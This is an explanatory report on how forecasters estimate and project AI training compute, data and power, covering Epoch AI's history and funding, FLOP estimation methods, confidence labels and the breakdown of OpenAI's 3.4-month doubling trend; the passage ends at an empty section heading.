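# Forecasting the inputs to AI: how compute, data and power are projected, and how accurate the projections have been

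## What input forecasts are and who makes them

An AI input forecast estimates how much of a resource AI developers will use, or could obtain, at a future date. The inputs to building and running AI systems are computer chips, text and other data, electricity, and money. A few research groups, mostly small nonprofits, have made such forecasts since the mid-2010s. Governments, energy agencies and writers of AI scenarios now use their numbers.

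A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and training sets those numbers. To train a language model, a developer runs thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the numbers slightly to make later predictions more accurate. These fragments are called tokens. A token is about 0.8 of an English word, so 1,000 tokens make a page or two of prose.

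Epoch AI, the nonprofit that does most of the measuring today, estimates that the data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, used by Amazon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. (The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and forecasters convert other chips into H100-equivalents so that they can add them up.) The site has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor, and cost about $35 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026).

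Although most people want to know what AI will be able to do, forecasters project its inputs partly because inputs can be counted. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) argued that better algorithms and data are hard to track, while computation ("compute") is "unusually quantifiable". Compute has also grown steadily. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) catalogued 123 notable systems and called the growth in compute "astonishingly regular".

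Compute also has a measurable link to performance. Researchers have found scaling laws, which Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* describes as simple numerical relationships between a model's size, its training data, its cost and how well it performs. Combining a scaling law with a projection of compute gives a rough projection of performance. The link is loose, because the laws mostly describe how well a model predicts text, and nobody has a comparable law for how well it does a job.

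### The units

FLOP and FLOP/s look alike and measure different things. A FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as a single multiplication, and forecasters use it for the total work of a training run. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of steps a chip performs each second. AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, makes a convenient example. Its creators trained it on two graphics cards for five to six days. Each card had a top speed of about 1.58 trillion FLOP/s, and OpenAI assumed that the cards ran at a third of that on average:

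2 cards × 1.58×10¹² FLOP/s × 475,000 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5×10¹⁷ FLOP

Many older sources write "FLOPS" for operations per second, which is easy to mistake for a total number of operations. OpenAI used a third unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations in total.

The largest training run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. That is a billion times AlexNet's total, a difference of nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Orders of magnitude make such large ranges easier to handle. On that scale, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two barely shifts the trend line, but the same error can lead to a wrong conclusion about whether growth slowed last year.

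A billionfold increase is also about thirty doublings. The two models are roughly thirteen years apart, so the doubling time is about five months. For a quantity that multiplies by *g* each year, the doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 / log *g*, so growth of 4x a year means a doubling every six months. A doubling time is useful only when the quantity and the period are stated. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, calculated that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, which means it doubles every seven months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a doubling time of nine months. The two figures don't conflict, because the second is for the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter and starts in 2024.

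Compute is also used for inference, which means running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. The same chips can often do both training and inference, so the world's stock of chips isn't enough to predict how large the biggest training run will be. OpenAI pointed out in 2018 that inference still took most of the compute that neural networks used, which left companies room to shift chips into training. FLOP/s is also a less accurate measure of capacity for inference than for training, because memory and the links between chips matter more for inference. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate from November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6x.

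Finally, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen over time, a trend called algorithmic progress. If a new model uses ten times the compute of an old one, and better methods make each operation three times as effective, its effective compute is thirty times as large.

### From AI Impacts to Epoch AI

Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded AI Impacts in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)* entry. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) announced grants of $8,700 and $49,310, enough for one part-time researcher until September 2016. AI Impacts published web pages, each on a single question or body of evidence, and its staff meant to keep revising them as disagreements came in.

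Some of the most useful pages dealt with price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared four earlier datasets and concluded that price-performance had grown tenfold roughly every four years for a quarter of a century. A 2017 follow-up, AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, found much slower growth for graphics chips since about 2011, tenfold every 10 to 16 years. The staff were unusually open about how they reached that figure. They looked for mistakes when their calculations gave unbelievable results, and they warned that the remaining errors would therefore lean toward results they already found believable, a risk for anyone who assembles such a dataset by hand.

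AI Impacts also estimated how much computing the human brain does. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, estimated communication instead of arithmetic, since moving information is often what slows a big computer down. She multiplied the number of synapses by how often neurons fire and got between 18 trillion and 640 trillion signals a second. That is one to thirty times the speed of the best supercomputer of the day on a comparable test.

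OpenAI's post in May 2018 brought the subject a much larger audience. OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, and thanked Grace for her help. Within two months, Carey (2018) examined the consequences in *Interpreting AI compute trends* on the AI Impacts blog. Four years later, Sevilla and colleagues began their review of earlier research with OpenAI's figure, and most of the other studies they covered extended or disputed it.

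Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to know how soon very powerful AI might arrive because its spending on AI risk depended on the answer. Its staff wrote long reports, collected in *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*. Joe Carlsmith (2020) estimated the brain's computing power by four methods. In her "biological anchors" report of the same year, Ajeya Cotra asked when developers could afford to train a system that would transform the economy. Tom Davidson (2023) asked how long AI would take to go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it. All three needed figures for compute, and in 2020 nobody was collecting them systematically.

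Jaime Sevilla, then a doctoral student in Aberdeen, noticed the gap that year. He and Pablo Villalobos spent their spare hours going through hundreds of papers and recording how much compute and data each model had used (Henshall, 2024, *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*). Volunteers joined them, and the group published its compute paper in early 2022. It found that people wanted more, and set up Epoch that April. The launch post, *Announcing Epoch*, named seven founders and said the group's purpose was to clarify when and how transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with effects as large as those of the industrial revolution. Epoch's purpose is broader today.

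In its first year Epoch had 13 staff and a $1.96 million grant from Open Philanthropy. By the end of 2025 it was an independent nonprofit with 21 full-time staff that had raised $10.3 million in a year, according to Epoch AI (2026). It published 14 reports and papers in 2025, down 30 percent, along with 38 short data analyses and four new public databases. Its model database now covers more than 3,200 systems, and others track chip sales, company finances and, through satellite images and building permits, data centers. Maintained databases are important to forecasters because they show changes in a trend that happen after a paper's data collection ends.

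### Users, clients and funders

Stanford's AI Index, a yearly compilation of AI statistics, relies heavily on Epoch AI's data and has paid for some of it. Henshall found Epoch's work in the Dutch government's policy paper on generative AI and in a scientific report on AI safety commissioned by the British government. The European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI both set stricter rules for models above a certain amount of training compute. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, who co-founded Epoch, told Henshall that its database had been invaluable for that kind of work. The International Energy Agency, a Federal Reserve research note and AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, also draw on Epoch's work.

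Many forecasts rely on one supplier's database. They may agree because they share this input, and an error in the database would affect all of them.

The funding is concentrated too. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists about $47.8 million in grants from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. These grants make up more than nine-tenths of the donations with a stated sum. Coefficient Giving funds work to reduce the risks of advanced AI, which looks more urgent if growth is fast. It also uses figures from Epoch's reports in its own estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. As of January 2026, two of the four members of Epoch's board were Cotra and Davidson, who wrote Open Philanthropy's forecasts. These ties are a reason to hesitate before treating the two organizations' forecasts as independent of each other, though they are not evidence of bias.

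Epoch's paying clients have their own interests in the subject. Google DeepMind commissioned a report on AI in 2030, which concluded that the likely obstacles to continued growth were surmountable. That conclusion suits the company, whose spending assumes the same. The Electric Power Research Institute, which commissioned a study of AI's power needs, works for an industry that builds to meet expected demand. The investment firms Sequoia and Bridgewater have also been clients. Epoch itself keeps part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor stocks, reasoning that they would gain value in the same futures where its work matters most.

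To guard against this, Epoch asks for full editorial control over anything it publishes, does no lobbying and makes no policy recommendations. It also promises to disclose research sponsorship and data-access deals with industry, though it may leave engagements under $30,000 off its list. It has fallen short on disclosure at least once, when OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, and Epoch told only the contributors who asked. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla called this a mistake and promised to name the funders of future benchmarks before release. For input forecasts, skeptics have a better safeguard than promises, because they can download the data for free and fit the trend again.

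Outsiders have a harder time checking what Epoch leaves out. In the discussion under *Announcing Epoch*, an Epoch member recalled at least three occasions when the group had dropped a project or cut information from an article, for reasons such as not wanting to draw attention to the topic.

### Projection and prediction

A projection is an estimate of what would happen if certain trends and assumptions held, while a prediction is the forecaster's best guess about what will happen, allowing for the chance that the trend breaks. The two can be the same number, and readers often confuse them.

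Grace's brain estimate shows how much a projection can depend on the assumed rate of change. She estimated that, at 2015 prices, computing on the scale of the brain cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. An earlier guess at AI Impacts, which she called "fairly wild", had the price falling tenfold every four years. If that was true, she wrote, the cost would reach $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years, between 2022 and 2029. The low estimate of $4,700 is 47 times the $100 target, or about 1.7 orders of magnitude, which takes about seven years at four years each. AI Impacts later found a slower rate for graphics chips, ten to sixteen years for each tenfold fall, and using that rate instead lengthens the wait to roughly 17 to 52 years. This substitution is only illustrative, because the slower rate describes the price of arithmetic and Grace was pricing communication.

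If the price were still far above $100 an hour in 2030, Grace's statement would have failed as a prediction but would stand as a projection, because its assumption turned out false. A grader who ignores the assumption blames her for a guess she openly labeled as one, but a grader who accepts every assumption can never show that a forecaster was wrong. It is sensible to grade separately whether prices fell as assumed, whether the conclusion followed, and whether the forecaster anywhere offered the result as a best guess.

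A projection with probabilities attached is still different from a prediction. In 2023 Epoch published a model that combined scaling laws with projections of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, and it gave a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2033. Sevilla stressed to Henshall that his colleagues' personal predictions ranged from a decade to a century away. The model's percentages covered uncertainty about its inputs but not the possibility that the model itself was wrong, which is presumably much of what his colleagues had in mind.

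OpenAI's 2018 post is harder to classify as a forecast. It cautioned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, but also said it would be a mistake to feel confident that the growth would stop in the short term. It gave no end date and no probability. Readers can measure how far later models strayed from the 3.4-month doubling trend, but OpenAI never quite said that models would follow it.

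## Estimating how much compute past models used

Few developers publish the total number of operations in a training run, so most points on a chart of training compute are outsiders' estimates. An outsider can estimate the total from the model's size and the amount of training data, or multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. If the developer discloses none of this, the estimate has to rely on the model's cost and test scores. The likely error ranges from about ten percent for a well-documented model to a factor of thirty for one whose developer discloses little.

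### Counting operations

OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Researchers multiply these two figures together and then multiply by six:

6 × 175×10⁹ parameters × 300×10⁹ tokens ≈ 3.15×10²³ FLOP

The six is the number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, which predicts a token, the chips multiply each parameter by an incoming number and add the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. The backward pass then works out how much each parameter contributed to the error. It takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group fills in its model database. If the developer trains on the same data twice, every token counts twice.

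For mixture-of-experts models, the shortcut should count only the parameters that each token passes through. It can also be wrong for small models. For the original Transformer, the 2017 translation model whose design GPT-3 inherited, Epoch added up the arithmetic layer by layer and got 3.1×10⁸ FLOP per token for the forward pass. Tripling that and multiplying by 7.5 billion tokens gives 7×10¹⁸ FLOP. The shortcut, applied to the model's 213 million parameters, gives 9.6×10¹⁸, which is 38 percent too high. Nearly all of the gap comes from 62 million parameters in tables that turn words into numbers, which the chips look up rather than multiply. Such tables make up less than one percent of GPT-3, so the shortcut is safer there.

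### Counting chips

The second method, which OpenAI used for AlexNet, depends on utilization, the share of their top speed that chips achieve in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and Epoch AI puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30 to 50 percent.

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 2-70B, a language model it released in 2023, for both methods. It used 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100, a chip with a top speed of about 3.12×10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Epoch AI assumed 40 percent utilization:

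1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12×10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 7.7×10²³ FLOP

Counting operations for 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens gives 8.4×10²³, which is 9 percent higher than the hardware-based estimate. The two would match if the chips had run at 43.5 percent of top speed. The agreement is good, but the methods aren't fully independent, because researchers mostly learn what utilization is normal by counting the operations in well-documented runs and dividing by the number the chips could have performed at top speed.

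Most cases need more guesswork. OpenAI wrote that training ImageGPT, a 2020 model that generates pictures, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip, but it did not give the number format. Chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so the format determines which top speed to use in the estimate. Epoch AI assumed 30 percent utilization and the 16-bit format, which a large company would probably have used in 2020, and estimated 8.1×10²¹ FLOP. For MedBERT, a small medical model whose number format was also not reported, the choice of format could change the estimate by a factor of four.

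For these reasons Epoch counts operations when it can. It has a utilization figure for only 63 of the 3,731 models in its documentation. A language model now helps fill in missing number formats, and in a check of 192 models it made errors on 4 percent.

### When the developer discloses neither

Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its Claude models or the hardware it trained them on, but Epoch AI has estimated their compute in a list of models that it believes used at least 10²⁵ FLOP.

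| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Label | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6×10²⁵ | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6×10²⁵ | Low-precision | Benchmark scores, remark about cost |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4×10²⁵ (1.1×10²⁵ to 1.0×10²⁶) | Low-precision | Remark about cost |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0×10²⁵ | Speculative | Comparison with earlier models |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5×10²⁶ (5×10²⁵ to 2×10²⁶) | Speculative | Comparison with earlier and rival models |

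The price of chip time converts a training cost into a compute estimate. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. If that means $30 million, and an H100 costs $2 an hour, the money buys 15 million chip-hours. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 40 percent utilization, those hours yield about 2×10²⁵ FLOP. These inputs are only illustrative. Epoch's range for the model is ninefold because "a few tens of millions" could mean $20 million or $50 million, and a company's real price for chip time can be well below or above the list price. For Mistral Large, a French model with a known training cost, Epoch used the price charged by Scaleway, a company that rents out chips.

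Researchers can also estimate a model's training compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate the compute of a model whose compute is undisclosed from that model's score. It takes the median of these estimates across benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch held out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the other models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3 405B was 2.6×10²⁵ FLOP, while the true figure was 3.8×10²⁵. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, whose estimate was 4.6 times too high.

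Five of the seven estimates in that test were too high. The sample is small, but there is good reason to expect errors in that direction. A developer with better algorithms gets a higher score from the same compute, so estimating compute from the score gives too high a figure. Epoch tried to limit the problem by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It gave no figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models it did estimate this way. The test included no model above 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, so it is weak evidence about the method's accuracy for the largest models.

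The method fails for reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering, so part of their score comes from inference compute, and Epoch lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 without an estimate. Video models have no common benchmarks, so Epoch compared the quality of their output with that of Meta's Movie Gen, whose training compute Meta had reported.

Some estimates depend on other estimates. Epoch reasoned that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably used 1 to 4×10²⁵ FLOP, that Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version, and that Opus 4, as a larger model, almost certainly used more than 3.5 Sonnet. The startup Inflection stated that Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4×10²⁴ FLOP given Epoch's estimate of 2.1×10²⁵ for GPT-4. But Inflection had already reported 1.0×10²⁵ for the weaker Inflection-2, so Epoch raised its figure for Inflection-2.5 by 19 percent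 to match. Epoch did not change its GPT-4 estimate, although the same reasoning would put GPT-4 at 2.5×10²⁵ or more.

### Reading the confidence labels

The main database uses its own confidence labels, which Epoch AI defines as 90 percent confidence intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 31. A speculative estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore has a 90 percent interval of about 3×10²³ to 3×10²⁶, nearly a thousandfold range. The label covers parameters, dataset size and compute, and describes whichever of the three is least certain.

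The labels in the list of the largest models don't fully match the database's definitions. GPT-4 is "low-precision" in the list, but the guide to the database uses it as an example of a speculative estimate. The note on Claude Opus 4 gives only a fourfold range, far narrower than the database's definition of "speculative" would allow. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has a "high-precision" figure, but Epoch calls it preliminary because Meta was still training the model. The notes on individual entries are more informative than the labels and are worth reading before using a single model's figure.

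Definitions have changed too. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the labels became 90 percent intervals only in June 2024, and in May 2025 Epoch clarified which models count as "frontier". Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines frontier models as the top 10 by training compute when they came out, while the database's documentation uses the top 5. That choice alone can change a trend line for "frontier models".

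### The decline in disclosure

OpenAI published both of the numbers needed to calculate GPT-3's training compute in 2020, but published neither for GPT-4 in 2023, so Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Other leading companies also stopped publishing such details.

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Nine had high-precision compute estimates, fourteen had low-precision ones and ten were speculative. Epoch gave no figure for eight of the speculative ones. None of the 19 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic has a high-precision estimate. The models that do are from other developers, including Meta, Nvidia, xAI and several Chinese companies. The list gives a figure for all three models that OpenAI and Google released in 2023, but for only one of their six from 2025. Secrecy explains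 only part of that drop, because the benchmark method stopped working for the newest models at about the same time.

The wider database doesn't show the same decline. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reported that 44 of 70 notable models from 2023 that came from a new training run had a compute figure. Since 2010, the yearly number of models with a figure has grown by 18 percent a year, compared with 12 percent for all notable models. So the information is disappearing mainly for the largest models, where it is most needed to track the largest training run.

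### Which models enter the database

Epoch AI's database held more than 3,700 models in late November 2026, according to *AI scaling*, and about 38 percent of them have a compute figure. A model can be included if reliable documents show that it exists, if it learns from data, and if someone has trained it, which excludes purely theoretical designs, even famous ones.

Most trend studies use a subset of "notable" models, currently about 30 percent of the total. Under the criteria in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model qualifies if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, the best result of its time on a recognized task, or comparable historical importance. It also qualifies if its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive run to date, whichever is greater. Epoch's staff can add other models at their discretion.

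The cost threshold rises with the record. A $3 million model would qualify on cost when the record was $200 million, but not once the record passed $300 million. Small models are therefore increasingly likely to be left out. In May 2025, at least 324 models had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, but Epoch AI considered only 156 of them notable. The average notable model isn't representative of the average model, and a trend in averages partly reflects which models qualify. A trend in the largest training runs mostly avoids this problem.

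Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018, and thin before 2010. Epoch usually adds prominent models within days, but obscure ones can take months, so the latest part of any chart is incomplete. This delay affects forecasts. The yearly number of notable models with a compute figure has dipped slightly since 2021. If the dip is real, growth since 2010 has averaged 18 percent a year, and continuing at that rate would give 162 such models in 2030. In its most aggressive scenario, Epoch treated the dip as entirely a reporting delay and extended the 25 percent annual growth from 2010 to 2021, which gives 310.

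Estimates of past compute leave out models that companies never announce. Epoch argued in 2025 that the largest models at any time would probably be publicly known. That may be true of models released as products, but companies can also train models for their own use, and outsiders have no good way to check how often they do.

Epoch counts training runs and leaves out most models that a developer makes by training an existing one further. For example, it counts DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and the underlying model, V3, as one. The rule saves Epoch from tracking thousands of variants, but it's hard to apply when a developer won't disclose which model it started from. Epoch gives o1 and o3 their own entries, even though it thinks OpenAI probably built them on an existing frontier model.

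### Why the errors are shared

When a forecaster fits a line through compute estimates for many models, random errors partly cancel out, but errors in the same direction don't. If every estimate in the database were twice the true value, the growth rate would be unaffected, but if only the recent estimates were too high, growth would look faster than it was.

Errors in compute estimates affect the growth rates calculated from them. GPT-3 used 3.15×10²³ FLOP, and Grok 4, about five years later, used roughly 5×10²⁶, which implies growth of about 4.4x a year. If the Grok 4 figure were wrong by a factor of three, the limit of the database's error range for its best entries, growth would be 3.5x or 5.4x a year. A trend line fitted to dozens of models is much less sensitive to an error in any one of them. However, benchmark-based estimates are all for recent models and may all be somewhat high,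 which would bias the growth rate upward, while missing the largest secret training runs would bias it downward.

Comparing published forecasts won't reveal either problem, because so many of them are based on Epoch's data. Estimates of installed chips and satellite tracking of data centers are a better check, even when Epoch makes them, because they are based on different evidence. The number of chips a company has also limits how much compute it can use for training.

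### The dispute over FLOP/s

Some researchers doubt that FLOP/s is still a useful measure of computing power. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the EA Forum, begins its list of caveats with the long-standing concern that datasheet figures describe peak performance. Real performance also depends on memory, the links between chips, and software, so identical chips in two data centers can do very different amounts of useful work.

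The variety of new chips makes this worse. Most AI chips keep a model in separate memory next to the processor and spend much of their time fetching data from it. Groq and Cerebras instead build large amounts of memory into the chip itself. FuriosaAI designed its chip around a more complex basic operation than a graphics chip uses. A chip with a modest FLOP/s figure may therefore outperform one with a much higher figure at some jobs. If so, forecasters who extend the trend for graphics chips could miss a sudden gain from a different design, and should project each type of chip separately. But most of the new types have a short history, so there is little data to project from.

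The objection hardly affects estimates of past training compute. The operation count for GPT-3 is the same whatever chips OpenAI used, and developers trained nearly all the large models in the database on graphics chips or similar ones, such as Google's TPUs. Epoch does ignore differences in precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one. Part of the growth in FLOP therefore comes from developers switching to lower-precision operations, which chips can do faster.

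FLOP/s is most misleading for inference. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory again, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Epoch responded to this problem in November 2026 with its Inference Performance Index. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compared chips by their memory and the links between chips, as well as by their FLOP/s.

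Epoch estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for running AI agents, but only 2.5 times its speed in 8-bit arithmetic, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). Comparing the two by FLOP/s would therefore understate the improvement by a factor of ten. Epoch also compared two systems that use the same generation of Nvidia silicon, and the one linking chips in groups of 72 had about 1.9 times as much capacity per chip as the one linking them in groups of eight.

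An index like this has to assume a particular workload, and a system's output depends heavily on the workload. MLCommons, a group that runs standard hardware tests, published results in November for Vera Rubin NVL72, a newer Nvidia system. Nexithon Technologies reported that with 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens a second in total but only about 32 for each user. With five requests, the total fell to 804 tokens a second, but each user got 161. The system's total output thus varied sixtyfold with no change in its FLOP/s.

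Epoch's index models the work of AI agents, so its results may not carry over to chatbots or to whatever people mainly use AI for in 2030. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined the index with chip sales, and the resulting growth rates imply that each unit of computing speed could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A forecast of how many AI agents the world can run would miss that gain if it used only FLOP/s.

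## Extending the trend in the largest training runs

Once forecasters have compute estimates for enough models, they can fit a line to the past and read off its value at a future date. Training compute grows by multiplication, so they plot its logarithm against each model's release date, which turns steady exponential growth into a straight line:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t

Here C is a model's training compute in FLOP, t is its release date in years, b is the slope in orders of magnitude per year, and a sets the height of the line. The usual method, least-squares regression, chooses a and b to minimize the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. A slope of 0.6 means that compute grows by a factor of 10^0.6, or about 4, each year and doubles every six months. At that rate, compute grows 63-fold in three years.

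Forecasters who agree on this arithmetic still reach very different results, because they choose different models and start the trend at different dates. Small differences in slope also compound. If the true slope is 0.7 orders of magnitude per year instead of 0.6, a five-year forecast will be too low by a factor of about three.

### How the choice of models moves the slope

Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010, close to the rate in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled every 5.6 months. The estimate is almost the same, 5.7 months, if the later period starts in 2012 with AlexNet, which many histories treat as the start of the modern era of AI.

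The starting date matters much more for the biggest models. In late 2015 a separate group of very large models seemed to appear, beginning with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo. From 2016 to 2022 the compute used to train these models doubled only every 10.7 months. That estimate is based on 19 models and has a 95 percent interval of 7.9 to 25.6 months. Sevilla and colleagues picked the models partly by eye and then set a statistical cutoff that reproduced their picks, though two looser cutoffs gave similar doubling times.

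By May 2024 the database held about three times as many compute estimates, and Epoch AI fitted lines to several subsets of it. The last column of the table extends each growth rate for five years.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 1,200x |
| Top 10 by compute at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4,200x |
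| Top 10, without two AlphaGo models | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 1,300x |
| Top 10, with those two models | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3x | 390x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 77,000x |
| Top 10 language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3,100x |

The highest five-year figure is about 200 times the lowest, although all six rows come from the same database. The two AlphaGo models, Master and Zero, used so much compute for their time that including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterward. Epoch AI left them out of its preferred fit because most of their compute went into simulating games. That choice is defensible, but it raises the five-year projection more than threefold.

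Language models grew so fast because they started small. They caught up with the largest models of any kind around 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, and then grew at about the same pace as the rest of the frontier. A forecaster who extended the 9.5x rate would be assuming that this catch-up growth continues. Estimates from narrower samples are even less reliable. OpenAI's five flagship GPT models alone give 10.9x a year, with a 90 percent interval from 4x to 63x.

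For the rows that start in 2018 and 2020, Epoch AI let the trend line bend once, at the date that gave the best fit. It compared straight and bent lines using a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. For the top 10 models, the bent line scored better in all 1,000 random resamples of the data, so growth at the frontier almost certainly slowed between late 2016 and 2019. For notable models as a whole, a straight line scored about as well. Estimated growth at the frontier stays between 5.2x and 5.4x whether the frontier is defined as the top 5 models, the top 20 or any number in between.

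Researchers still get new growth rates by choosing different models. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fitted a line to twelve representative models, from AlexNet to an estimate for 2026, and got 3.5x a year. Starting from 3×10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, that rate would give about 10^31.4 FLOP in 2035. Growth of 4.2x a year would give 10^32.1, five times as much, and the paper's most optimistic scenario, 10x a year, would give 10^35.5.

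### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's 2018 trend ran from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which used about 300,000 times as much compute. That is 18 doublings in just over five years, or one every 3.4 months. The sample was fifteen systems that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough detail available to estimate how much they used.

OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years with enough economic incentive, because startups were designing chips for AI and researchers kept finding ways to spread a training run over more chips. The largest runs also used hardware that had cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware.

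OpenAI's trend stopped almost at once. Lyzhov pointed out in a 2021 check, summarized by Sevilla and colleagues, that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. The record for training compute had doubled less than once in three years, after doubling about ten times in the three years before. To match OpenAI's trend in early 2021, a model would have needed roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute. GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million to train, so such a model would have cost nearly half a billion dollars.

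The factor of 100 is how far GPT-3 fell below the fitted line. Measured from AlphaGo Zero, the shortfall is much larger, because forty months of doubling every 3.4 months would have led to a training run more than 2,000 times the size of GPT-3's. AlphaGo Zero was presumably far above the line. A forecast therefore depends on the starting point as well as the growth rate.

Sevilla and colleagues fitted their own, larger dataset over the same period and got a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI hadn't made an arithmetic mistake. They considered two explanations for the later slowdown. The first was that compute may have followed a single trend that became less steep after 2017. The second, which they preferred, was that OpenAI's sample mixed ordinary models with the first very large ones, which made a one-time jump in what companies were willing to spend look like a steep trend.

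Epoch AI later tentatively suggested another reason. Before 2018, researchers may have been using far less compute than they could have, so they could scale up training runs quickly just by adding chips, until runs above about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters. This fits OpenAI's history of the period, in which most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics chips and the large ones from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. Growth from such a low base is weak evidence of how fast a company can expand once it is using thousands of chips.

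If the trend had continued until July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, the largest run would have used about 1.5×10³⁰ FLOP, some 3,000 times Grok 4's total. Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). At the same price per operation, the larger run would have cost $1.5 trillion, more than the figure for yearly global hardware spending in OpenAI's post.

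Ben Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the 3.4-month figure should make people expect, by default, a slowdown fairly soon, at a disappointing level of capability. Some readers had instead taken it as a sign that very capable AI was close. Garfinkel reasoned that if AI's achievements by 2018 had taken more compute than people had assumed, then each unit of compute had produced less progress than they had assumed. Faster growth in compute was also harder to sustain. In other fields, such as drug development, people usually treat rapidly rising research spending as a bad sign for future progress.

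He allowed for one exception. If reaching some threshold, such as the computing power of the brain, were nearly enough to produce very capable AI, faster growth would bring the date forward, perhaps from ten years away to five. But he doubted that anyone could make a convincing case for such a threshold.

Garfinkel was right that the growth couldn't last, but progress didn't stall when the growth did. OpenAI trained GPT-3 during the lull with little more compute than AlphaGo Zero. Garfinkel's argument also works in reverse. If AI improves a great deal while compute grows slowly, either a given increase in compute yields more progress than the 3.4-month trend implied or better methods account for more of the progress, and an input forecast can't show which.

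### The 2022 projection

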